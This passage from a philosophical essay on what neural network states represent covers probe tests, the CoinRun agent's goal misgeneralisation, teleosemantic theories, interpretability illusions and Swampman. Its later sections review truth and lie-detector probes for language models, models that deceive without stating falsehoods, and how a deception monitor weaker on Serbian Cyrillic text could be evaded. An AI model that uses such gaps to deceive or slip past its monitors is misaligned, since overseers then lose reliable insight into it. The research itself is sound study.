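If a probe predicts Z well on new inputs, the activations are guaranteed to carry more than some threshold amount of information about Z. Dretske's strict notion of information leaves no room for error, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that other notions may. On Harding's notion, the pattern of activations across many inputs carries the information, so a single activation can still be wrong.

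Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so an intervention has to shift the output of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. It also has to leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, and the model's output has to change in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model puts 99 per cent on "is" and 1 per cent on "are". If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two to about 50 per cent each. If the model instead put 99 per cent on "was", its output might be worse, but that wouldn't show that it had been using singular and plural.

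For "waltzes", we would adjust the activations until the probes predict "noun". If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. Harding thinks an interchange intervention, which copies in activations from another sentence, gives weaker evidence of error. It shows what would happen if the model represented the word as it did in another case, and the model may have been wrong in that case too.

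Williams and colleagues use this framework to illustrate what philosophy can offer interpretability, though they treat the question of what fixes a representation's content as still open. Harding's test for error doesn't settle that question either. The test doesn't refer to training, so we could run it on a file of unknown origin. But we would have to supply a true label for each input and a score that ranks the outputs. This is easy to overlook with "waltzes" because everyone agrees that it is a noun.

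Harding uses Nicholas Shea's theory as an illustration. In that theory, a representation is incorrect relative to a task that selection or learning has stabilised, so history helps to set the standard for error. Harding openly stipulates the task instead, and it need not be one that anybody trained the model for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this for her purposes but argues that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task.

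Whether the unit was in error on the green circle depends on which task we stipulate. If the task is to detect circles, it was in error, because pushing z above zero makes it fire and improves the score. If the task is to detect red, it was correct not to fire. Strictly speaking, the correction for shape breaks one of Harding's conditions, because pushing z above zero also makes a colour probe predict "red". She allows for such cases, since it may be indeterminate which of two properties the activations represent if the two went together in the training data and no intervention can separate them.

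Some philosophers would drop the third criterion, that a representation can be in error. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a list of signs that something is a representation needn't include the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has its own accuracy requirement and treats the criterion as redundant. Both papers may be right about what belongs on the list, but researchers still need correct answers to compare with when they measure a model's accuracy or report that it got something wrong.

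### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard for whether a state is correct might come from what training selected for, what the designer specified, what the state does for the system now, later correction, or the choice of whoever interprets the network. A video game experiment helps to compare these options.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun as a test for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

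*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained for 200 million time steps. With the coins moved, the agent collected them in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept moving right past the coin rather than seeking it out. More varied training changes this behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then handle coins anywhere in it.

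Suppose the original agent has an internal state, G, that picks out a direction and makes the agent go that way. If G represents the direction of the coin, it is wrong whenever the coin is behind the agent. But if G represents the direction of the end of the level, it is right, and the agent is competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour in the second way and call it goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

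### Selection in training

Selection gives a clearer answer here than it did for the circle unit. The game rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, not for reaching the end. A follower of Millikan can say that moving right was rewarded in training only because it led to the coin. G therefore represents the direction of the coin and is in error when the coin is elsewhere. The reward code even covers cases that never came up in training, since an agent that reached the end without the coin would have received no reward.

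Other historical theories don't support this verdict. G matched both the coin and the end of the level throughout training, so Dretske's notion of indication can't be used to determine which one G represents. Harding notes that followers of Karen Neander usually deny that a state misrepresents when nothing inside the system has malfunctioned and only the environment has changed. On their view, G did what training had selected it to do, in a level where this no longer worked.

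If error depends on selection, identical agents can also differ in whether they make mistakes. Suppose a second programmer writes a version of the game that rewards reaching the end of the level instead. If both versions give reward at the same moments in every training level, the same random seed will produce the same agent. On the Millikan-style view, G is in error in the first agent and correct in the second, and we couldn't find out which was which by testing them.

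### The designer's specification

CoinRun's designers wrote that the goal was to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That phrase mentions both the coin and the end, but their code rewards only the coin, so the agent failed by their specification.

A specification can describe what people want from a system now. Suppose a game studio finds the old agent and uses it to check that players can get from one end of a new level to the other. An agent that runs past coins works perfectly for this purpose. A claim of error based on a current specification is ahistorical, but it isn't narrow, because it depends on what people want as well as on the network. Disputes over such claims are easy to settle if someone has written the specification down.

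However, a specification usually covers the behaviour of the whole agent and none of its internal states. An agent that falls into lava also fails to collect the coin, but we needn't conclude that it was wrong about where the coin was. Harding's test can help link the failure to a particular state. If changing G to point to the coin makes the agent collect it, then G was at least part of the problem. To say that G was in error, we still have to decide that G should have tracked the coin, and not only that the agent should have collected it. The gap between specified behaviour and internal states is larger for a language model, since nobody writes a specification for individual directions in its layers.

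### What the state does for the system now

Some philosophers still link content to function but define functions by present facts rather than history. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark 2023) examines two of these theories in detail.

Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, as when the body keeps its temperature steady by detecting departures from a goal and acting to reduce them. On his theory, a toad's brain state represents prey if a system in the toad regulates the state to match the presence of prey, which requires the system to be disposed to change the state whenever it stops matching. Bence Nanay bases functions on what would help an organism survive and reproduce. His theory covers the states that guide actions directly, such as the one that controls how far you reach for a cup. Such a state represents a property if carrying information about that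 property would contribute to the organism's fitness.

These theories seem to disagree about G. When the coin moves, the agent doesn't change G to match, so on Schroeder's theory G doesn't represent the coin. If the agent does adjust G to keep heading for the end of the level, G represents the end of the level and is correct. Nanay's theory needs some changes because a program has no offspring. The nearest thing to fitness may be whether people keep running and copying the program. If they want an agent that collects coins, carrying information about the coin would help G keep the program in use, so on Nanay's theory that is G's function and G is in error.

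Hundertmark argues that any theory of this kind faces a dilemma. Schroeder's theory depends on what a system would do if a state stopped matching the world, and Nanay's on what would happen if a state carried the right information. Both outcomes depend on the rest of the body and on the environment, so each theory has to specify which body and environment count.

If a state's content depends on the system's actual circumstances, that content is too easily lost. A blindfolded person's visual system can't adjust its states to match the scene, so on Schroeder's theory those states would have no content. Yet people can have visual hallucinations in complete darkness. Similarly, if people protected an animal and controlled its breeding so closely that nothing it did affected its fitness, Nanay's theory would imply that the states guiding its movements have no content. Nanay uses these states to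 distinguish actions from mere movements, so the animal would no longer be acting at all. By the same reasoning, G would lose its content whenever someone disconnected the agent from the game.

The alternative is to count only standard conditions. We already do this when we say that a sugar cube wrapped in cling film is soluble. It would dissolve under standard conditions, which don't include the film. For a visual system, standard conditions would include light, healthy eyes and working connections to the rest of the brain. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible explanation of what makes these conditions standard is that everything works as designed in them. But design is a historical notion, closely tied in biology to natural selection, so a theory that relies on it is no longer ahistorical.

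He considers several replies. He finds the least promising to be accepting that content comes and goes with circumstances, because this fits neither our intuitions nor the role of representations in explanations. A better reply is to define standard conditions without mentioning history. This is easier for networks than for animals, since developers often publish instructions for connecting a network and formatting its inputs. Current instructions could explain why G keeps its content while the agent is disconnected. They are less useful for deciding whether G is in error, because instructions about image size don't specify whether a level with the coin in the middle is standard. If the standard levels are the ones the agent was trained on, the definition depends on training history after all, as Hundertmark would expect.

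The reply he finds most promising bases functions on types instead of individuals, so a state's function depends on what states of its type do. Nanay doubts that we can sort the parts of organisms into types without circularity. This is much less of a problem for networks, where two copies belong to the same type if their files match. We could say that G represents whatever it tracks in most of the copies now running. That seems workable for a popular model with thousands of copies in similar use. But if most of the copies moved to a different game, G's content would also change in the rest, even though nothing about them or their surroundings had changed.

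### Later correction

Buckner's alternative to Dretske's theory applies to systems that predict their next inputs and revise themselves when the predictions fail. Suppose such a system takes a plastic decoy for a duck. Its duck state leads it to predict quacking and feathers. When neither appears, it can revise the state without being told that the decoy isn't a duck, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking.

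Over many revisions, the state tends to settle where prediction errors stay low. Buckner bases its content on this likely end point:

1. A state N currently responds to a set of features F in an environment E.
2. Properly functioning error-correction learning makes it likely that, if N is revised at all, it will come to indicate some property F⁺ better in E.
3. N therefore represents F⁺ already, and is in error when it occurs without F⁺.

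Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so we can't tell from her past abilities that she was wrong. Because she would predictably learn to tell them apart, Buckner concludes that her state already represented cats. On this account, the learner need not ever have performed perfectly, and a state can represent only what the learner could really come to distinguish.

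The theory is harder to apply to a network with frozen weights. Buckner says that if frogs can't learn to stop snapping at pellets, however often they are fooled, the state behind the snapping has no forward-looking content. He also refuses to assign any agent contents that go beyond what it could learn to discriminate. A frozen classifier resembles the frog, because it will give the same wrong answer to the same picture every time. The words "if N is revised at all" might be read as allowing a frozen state to have forward-looking content, as long as further training would improve it, but Buckner's treatment of frogs counts against that reading. The classifier might still have the simpler kinds of content that Buckner allows for, but he traces these to natural selection and basic forms of learning, so they depend on the past.

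Unlike the frog, a frozen network can be made to learn again at any time, but how its weights would change also depends on the training program and the new data. If the shape team resumed training with some green circles, its unit would probably come to respond to shape, while the colour team's would continue to respond to colour. The two units would then represent different things now because of what their teams might do later. Buckner can't use this example, because he excludes training on labels. A programmer who supplies the right answers has already settled what a theory of content is supposed to explain. Next-word prediction fits his theory better, since the next word comes from the text.

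A language model with frozen weights can also adapt within a conversation by using a correction in one message to improve its next answer. Buckner might count this as a limited kind of revision, but its effects normally end with the conversation. His account is also hard for interpretability researchers to apply, because he assigns contents to whole agents and most of their claims are about parts of a model. His definition requires learning to be "properly functioning", so he needs to explain proper functioning without appealing to what the learning mechanism was selected for.

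The CoinRun agent had finished learning by the time of the test. If it is never trained again, it will keep running past coins, so on Buckner's theory it is like the frog and doesn't misrepresent the coin. If training resumed on the original levels, there would be no errors to correct. If it resumed on levels with the coin in different places, G would probably come to track the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on more varied levels learned to pursue the coin, as did *Goal Misgeneralization*, though this is indirect evidence about retraining an existing agent. We might then say that G had represented the coin all along. But the correction would come from a reward that a programmer had defined, and Buckner could object to this for the same reason that he objects to labels.

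### The interpreter's choice

The remaining option is for the researcher to choose the standard, as Harding does when she stipulates a task. When the coin is behind the agent, G is in error if the chosen task is collecting coins and correct if it is reaching the end. The claim "relative to the task of collecting coins, G is in error" holds of every duplicate of the agent in the same level, including the one that was rewarded for reaching the end. The claim doesn't mention training, and other researchers can test it once they know the task.

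The drawback is that whether G is in error depends partly on the task the researcher chooses. Dretske warned that if nothing settles what a system is supposed to indicate, we can always clear it of error by changing our minds about what that is. Two researchers who choose different tasks can agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about whether G is wrong. They can avoid the dispute by stating the task each time, but then neither has shown that G is in error without qualification, as defenders of historical theories promise to do.

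After we choose a task for the agent, we still have to find out whether its activations misrepresent anything. Suppose we choose collecting coins and then find that no probe can read the coin's position from the activations. By Harding's criteria, the activations don't misrepresent the coin's position, because they don't represent it at all. The agent fails at the task, but not because one of its states is wrong about where the coin is. If a probe does succeed, we can change the activations to give the correct position and see whether the agent goes to the coin.

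Some interpretations also predict behaviour better than others. If the agent were after the coin but mistaken about where it was, we would expect it to stop or turn back when it came across one, but it generally carries on to the end of the level. The hypothesis that it is heading for the end predicts this, as well as what it will do in a level with no coin. So for predicting behaviour, it is better to say that the agent pursued another goal than that it misrepresented the coin. We can reach that conclusion by watching the finished agent in new levels, without knowing which reward it was trained on.

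## Does the choice of test inputs bring training history back in?

The CoinRun agent looks like a coin collector on its training levels. Langosco and colleagues had to move the coins to discover that it wasn't one. Evidence about what a network represents always comes from particular inputs, which researchers have to choose. If the right choice were always the network's training inputs, claims about representations would depend on training even when they didn't mention it.

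### Agreement depends on the inputs

To measure how well a property P describes a unit, we can draw inputs x from a distribution D and calculate

A(P, D) = the probability that the unit gives the right answer about whether x has P

where firing counts as "yes" and silence as "no". For the shape-and-colour unit, suppose a proportion m of the pictures are mismatched, meaning that they show green circles or red squares. Agreement with "circle" is then 1 − m, while agreement with "red" is 1 whatever m is.

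| Test pictures | Agreement with "circle" | Agreement with "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, none mismatched | 100% | 100% |
| 2 per cent mismatched | 98% | 100% |
| All four combinations equally common | 50% | 100% |
| All four equally common, in faded colours | 100% | 50% |

The last row also assumes that the earlier layers give faded colours smaller values, so that c is 0.2 for pale red and −0.2 for pale green. A pale green circle then gives z = 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16, and the unit fires. With colours this faint, shape alone determines whether the unit fires. So "the unit detects red" also holds only for inputs with strong enough colours.

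The unit gives the wrong shape for every mismatched picture. Its score in the second row is as high as 98 per cent only because few of the pictures are mismatched.

The formula 0.3s + 0.7c avoids this problem because it gives the right output for any values of s and c, however common they are. We need a distribution of inputs when we compare the unit with properties of the pictures, such as being red.

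Real networks have the same ambiguity. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, so the labels "fish" and "fingers" would both fit well on photographs of anglers with their catch. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) describes an automatic method that labelled a "mammal" feature "animal". The examples contained plenty of mammals but few other animals, so there was little evidence against the broader label.

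### One neuron, several labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to label neurons from their most activating inputs, using several collections of sentences. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the most activating sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone using only one collection would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

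Two annotators looked at each list of ten top sentences, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of lists of random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections, and randomly chosen directions in activation space produced patterns as often as neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction in one region are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has no general meaning.

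Some directions did better. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of the word-neuron pairs they examined in any single collection, but of only about 2 per cent in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of novels. So even if we looked only at these two kinds of text, neuron 221 would seem to be about dated events in one and about pockets and briefcases in the other.

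More recent work tests labels that a language model writes after reading a feature's top examples. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) uses Serbian, which has Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and a fixed rule for converting one into the other. The same sentence can therefore be written in both with only the letters changed. Karne selected features of the language model Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing a topic and that fired for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" should fire for a sentence about a skier in any language.

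Late in the network, these features missed 7 per cent of the sentences when they were reworded in English and 15 per cent in the original Russian translation. They missed 26 per cent in Serbian written in Latin letters and 35 per cent in Serbian written in Cyrillic. The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably larger than the real one, because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. That choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, which is the more striking result.

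The order matches how common each kind of text is on the web. English accounts for 40 to 45 per cent of pages in a large web archive, Russian for 6 to 7 per cent, and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent, most of it probably in Latin letters. Karne concludes that these labels are really claims about the inputs a model has seen most.

But we can describe this pattern without referring to the training history that explains it. Karne measured the misses on the finished network and could only estimate what was in its training data. We could correct a label to "Olympic athletes, less reliable in Serbian" without knowing why the feature is less reliable in that language.

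### Autoencoders and circuits

Karne's features came from sparse autoencoders, models that split a network's activations into many rarely active features. An autoencoder approximates each activation vector h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Most of the f values are zero for any given input. The autoencoder's own training chooses the directions that keep the average error low over some body of text. If that text contained no Serbian, a direction useful only for Serbian would not reduce the error.

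In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on text that each language model had written itself, given only the marker for the start of a text. To measure stability, they trained two autoencoders from different random starting points and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent matched when the autoencoders used the model's own text, compared with 13 to 22 per cent for three datasets of instructions and answers, which are unlike the text Pythia was trained on.

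Text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23 per cent, although both models had the same training data. This suggests that the result depends on which text a model assigns high probability to, and not only on the text it was trained on, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only two starting points. Using a model's own writing also has limits, since for five other models at least one of two collections of web text gave more stable features.

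The random starting point of an autoencoder's training also affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only that starting point, and in one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B only 30 per cent of the features matched across runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. The mismatch may be less serious than it sounds, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that different sets of features cover similar parts of the space.

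Circuits depend on a choice of inputs too. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on a task, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* notes that researchers usually define a task as a distribution over prompts. It adds that a circuit faithful on the whole distribution is also faithful on any part of it, to within the same tolerance. That is true if the circuit has to match the network on every prompt, but not if faithfulness is an average over prompts. A circuit that fails completely on 2 per cent of prompts and succeeds on the rest scores 98 per cent overall but zero on the prompts where it fails.

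*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that averages can hide failures in this way, and cites a study in which circuits did poorly on adversarial examples, inputs chosen to make them fail. One safeguard is to find a circuit on one version of a task and test it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this, and counts a drop in performance as a failure only if it exceeds what chance differences between prompt samples would explain.

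### Probes for truth

If a probe could detect whether a language model internally treats a statement as true, we could use it to identify lies. But a probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its own training data.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements labelled true or false about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a subject they hadn't been trained on. The researchers then negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated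 facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that nearly coincide with truth in such data, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these would have done well on the original statements.

The shape team could settle its ambiguity by testing a green circle, but researchers can't always run the equivalent test for truth. To separate "true" from "true and easy to verify", they need true statements that are hard to verify, which they would struggle to label correctly. Training history doesn't help much, because the sentences in a model's pre-training text aren't labeled as true or false.

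Another method, from Burns and colleagues, does without truth labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this quantity small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second rewards the probe for being confident. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, their probes satisfied both requirements but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. At two of the three layers they report in detail, the probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation. Logical consistency isn't enough to identify truth, because other properties satisfy it too. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't must also add up to 1.

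Better training data has since fixed some of these problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

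Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. But in that test, the model's instructions were enough to tell the true answers from the false ones. When both kinds of answer followed the same instructions to play a character, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

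Another test shows that many of the probes were tracking whether an answer followed instructions. The researchers asked the model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round on two of the other four tests. In the probes' training data, true answers had usually followed instructions too.

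Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, so that an obedient answer was not always a true one. It scored 0.98 with both kinds of answer after the same instructions, and 1.00 on the bracket test. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that confusion, but the score with the characters is real progress. They expect to find more confusions of this kind. On one newer model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their special tests but only 0.17 with the characters.

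Probes also need to be compared with simpler methods. In 2025, Anthropic reported that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful scored an average of 0.82 on the same scale. Its best method, which put the question to a model with extra training in honesty, averaged 0.88. Even a perfect truth probe might not catch every deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

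### Stating the inputs

All of these results depend on a choice of inputs, but we can state the inputs as part of the claim without referring to training history. For example, we can say "when all four combinations are equally common, this unit agrees with 'red' in every case and with 'circle' in half of them". Similarly, we can check that a thermometer is accurate between −10 and 40 degrees without knowing how the factory calibrated it.

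What matters is how we specify the inputs.

| Inputs over which we test the claim | Does the claim mention training? | Must internal duplicates share these inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of files | No | Yes |
| Text the model writes from an empty prompt | No | Yes, with the same way of choosing each token |
| Whatever users now send to the model | No | No |
| Whatever the model was trained on | Yes | No |

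The same files can appear in both the first and last rows. A researcher who tests a probe on a published training set may call it "the training data" just to identify the files. A claim about those files would be equally true of a duplicate network trained on something else. The claim depends on training history only if we mean that each network should be tested on the files it was trained on.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They check this by asking the finished model each question five times. Training explains why the model behaves like this by default, but this definition doesn't include training history either.

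Stating the inputs doesn't by itself tell us what a unit represents. "This unit represents red" mentions no inputs, but it still seems to mean more than any list of agreement figures. We could try to avoid choosing inputs by requiring agreement on every possible one, but almost no label would pass. "Red" would fail for our unit, which fires for a pale green circle. We could instead average over every possible picture, but if each arrangement of pixels counted equally, nearly all of the pictures would be meaningless noise. So some inputs have to count for more than others, and if those are the inputs the network was trained on, the claim depends on training history.

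### Should the training inputs count for more?

The best reason to give the training inputs priority is that a network's behaviour on other inputs may be an accident. Our unit gives colour more weight than shape only because of its random starting values. Someone who thinks that representing red is something a network must learn to do could reasonably deny that this accident makes the unit represent red. Similarly, Cho and colleagues call a feature "fake" if it is active on more than a tenth of random token strings, because they suspect that it reflects the autoencoder's data more than anything in the model.

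The training inputs are also hard to manipulate. If researchers can choose any test inputs, the shape team can test its unit only on red circles and green squares and report a perfect circle detector. Requiring tests on the training inputs would generally prevent this, but in this case the training inputs are exactly those pictures. A better rule would require researchers to report results on several distributions, including some where the features the unit might be detecting don't always occur together.

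However, the unit's response to colour is part of the network's behaviour even if it arose by accident. The starting values explain the response, but it will continue whether or not training favoured it. Sharkey and colleagues count the ability to predict what a network will do "even on arbitrary inputs" as part of understanding it. An account limited to the training data would miss the cases where prediction is hardest.

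For safety, the inputs a model receives in use matter more than the ones it was trained on, and rare inputs can matter most. If a monitor relied on a "deception" feature that worked worse in Serbian Cyrillic, anyone who knew this could evade the monitor more easily by writing in that script. The rarity of such text in training would not reduce this risk. The failure would also barely affect an average over everything users send, so researchers need to test rare and hostile inputs separately.

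Drawing test inputs from the training data is also difficult in practice, because many developers don't publish that data. This is one reason Cho and colleagues used text written by the models themselves. When a model is trained in several stages on different data, researchers still have to decide which stage's data to use.

The training inputs deserve special attention when we want to know why a network has a feature, or what training selected the feature for. They are just one set of inputs among many when we want to know what the feature does, or whether a monitor based on it will work. Giving them priority wouldn't even help the shape team show that its unit misrepresents a green circle, because both teams used the same pictures, and on those the unit's output matches both shape and colour every time.

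## What do untrained, hand-built and differently trained networks show?

The shape team and the colour team both trained their networks, whereas the duplicate that the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 has no relevant history at all. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the particles there form an exact copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, talks to Davidson's friends and family, who notice no difference. On any theory that bases content on past selection or learning, Swampman at first has no thoughts about anything.

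Such a coincidence is more likely for a small network. The unit in the shape-and-colour example has weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If someone drew two weights at random from 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, they would get this pair about once in 100 tries. The resulting unit would match both teams' units without having been trained. A language model has billions of weights, so random draws will practically never produce one.

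### Swampman and historical theories

Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. The dispute is only about whether his states are true or false in the ordinary way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone can agree that the same chemical activity occurs in his brain and Davidson's, that he doesn't remember Davidson's life, and that he is wrong if he thinks Davidson's house is his own.

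Ruth Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts, and she and Karen Neander deny that our intuitions count against this. They compare content to water. XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, isn't water, whatever people feel inclined to call it. Similarly, the nature of content depends on which theory best explains the contents of actual people's and animals' mental states, and if that theory is historical, Swampman only appears to have thoughts. Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car, except that the needle on the fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel in the tank. Dretske says the gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything, even though we would be tempted to say that it is.

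Millikan also argues that people belong to a historical kind, the human species, so we can't draw conclusions about Swampman from what we know about people. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that people are also physical objects, and what we know about how they fall off cliffs applies to Swampman too. Millikan still has to explain why facts about content apply to people as members of the species and not as physical objects. David Papineau argues in defence that a theory of content has to fit only the actual world, which has no swamp creatures. This defence is reasonable for people but weaker for networks, because researchers do make networks without training them.

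Others think the Swampman case refutes historical theories. Swampman would behave exactly as Davidson would, and some philosophers hold that a science should classify things by what they can cause. One reply is that this rule would count Swampman's kidneys as kidneys but exclude the failed kidneys of people on dialysis. The reply is good because a failed kidney, like a false belief, falls short of a standard, and a thing's present causal powers don't provide one.

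Part of the Swampman case's appeal also comes from consciousness. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that experience already has content. We don't have this reason to think that a unit that adds two numbers has content. A historical theory of what units represent could therefore be true even if the Swampman case refuted historical theories of human thought.

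### Content that comes later

On Shea's theory, a simple swamp system, which has no past, starts without content and gains it by interacting with its surroundings. In his account, correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds, and incorrect ones explain why it fails. Representations can therefore explain a system's behaviour only if the system has a standard of success, and he argues that a simple system with no past doesn't have one.

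The standard comes from what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, which means from various starting points and despite disturbances.
2. The outcome is a stabilised function of the system, or someone designed the system to produce it.

An outcome becomes a stabilised function if producing it helped systems of the same kind survive and reproduce, if the system learned to produce it through feedback, or, in an organism, if producing it helped that individual stay alive. Shea calls this a "very modern history" theory because even very recent learning counts.

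His simplest example is a robot that moves along a line. An internal state r correlates with the robot's position, another state t is fixed, and the difference δ = t − r determines the robot's speed and direction. Suppose t is 10. At position 4, δ is 6, so the robot moves right until it reaches 10, where δ is 0 and it stops. If there is a charging point at 10 and the robot has kept operating by recharging there, then reaching 10 is a task function. The state r represents the robot's position because this correlation helps explain how the robot reaches the charger. If a fault makes r read 3 too high, the robot stops at 7, and we can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresents the robot's position.

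Suppose that an earthquake in a workshop assembles the same robot, and a second tremor changes t to 7 before the robot has moved. Nothing yet makes 10 rather than 7 the right place to stop. Once the robot has recharged at 10 a few times, a change that sends it to 7 counts as a fault. Shea points out that if we tried to do without history by counting whatever a system now robustly does as success, a guided missile that always landed a kilometre north of its target would be succeeding.

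This theory is historical but doesn't require training. Suppose a randomly drawn unit were used on a factory belt, and people kept and copied it because it picked out red parts. It might then gain a function from being useful, since Shea's first kind of stabilisation includes cultural transmission. He also allows people to co-opt an existing system for a purpose. What a network represents could therefore depend on what happened to it after training, or on its later history if it was never trained.

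Shea also distinguishes two explanations of the robot's success. Its present workings explain how it reaches the charger, and its history explains why it has workings that suit the task. A researcher who wants only the first explanation can use r, t and δ and ignore the past. Shea needs history to say which outcomes count as success, but he argues this only for fairly simple, unconscious processes. He allows that a swamp person's conscious thoughts may have content from the start.

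### Looking optimised

Teleosemantics usually requires that some process actually shaped a state for a purpose. In the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers a substitute for this requirement. He thinks that a thing means what it was optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of optimisation. In historical optimisation, an actual process, such as evolution or gradient descent, did the optimising. In structural optimisation, we can predict the thing's features well by assuming that they serve a purpose, whatever produced them. For example, we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that she wants to win, and much about Swampman by assuming that his thoughts fit his surroundings.

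Structural optimisation makes no reference to the past, but it can count accidents as meaningful. Somewhere in the universe, for example, drifting particles will happen to spell out "1+1=2". Demski doubts that we can exclude such cases by saying that random motion is the better hypothesis about gas in general, because the hypothesis of a meaningful message does very well for that patch of gas at that moment. He thinks we can choose either kind of optimisation, depending on whether we want such accidents to have meaning.

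James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the post, objects that a theory without real optimisation is no longer teleosemantics. He would require one mechanism that produces a state and another that consumes it, whether or not either has a history. Swampman has both mechanisms, unlike the particles, which have neither. This requirement suits networks well because we can trace which later components use a unit's output. But Diacoumis accepts that without history it may be unclear which consumer the producer serves.

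For the shape-and-colour unit, structural optimisation favours red in both networks, because "it is there to detect red" correctly predicts the unit's response to all four pictures and "it is there to detect circles" correctly predicts only two. The shape team's unit therefore makes no mistake.

Structural optimisation may handle systematic errors better in larger systems. The missile's engine, fins and explosives all make sense if its purpose is to hit the target, and only one faulty setting doesn't fit, so we could call its behaviour an error without knowing who built it. A language model has enough parts for a similar argument, but Demski gives no way to measure how well a purpose fits them, and he describes his discussion as too loose for firm conclusions.

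Demski also tentatively suggests that the optimisation in these thought experiments comes from whoever thinks up or picks out the special case, and one commenter on the post argues the same. Similarly, someone who draws random weights for a network until a unit works has selected that unit, even though no training took place.

### Networks with random weights

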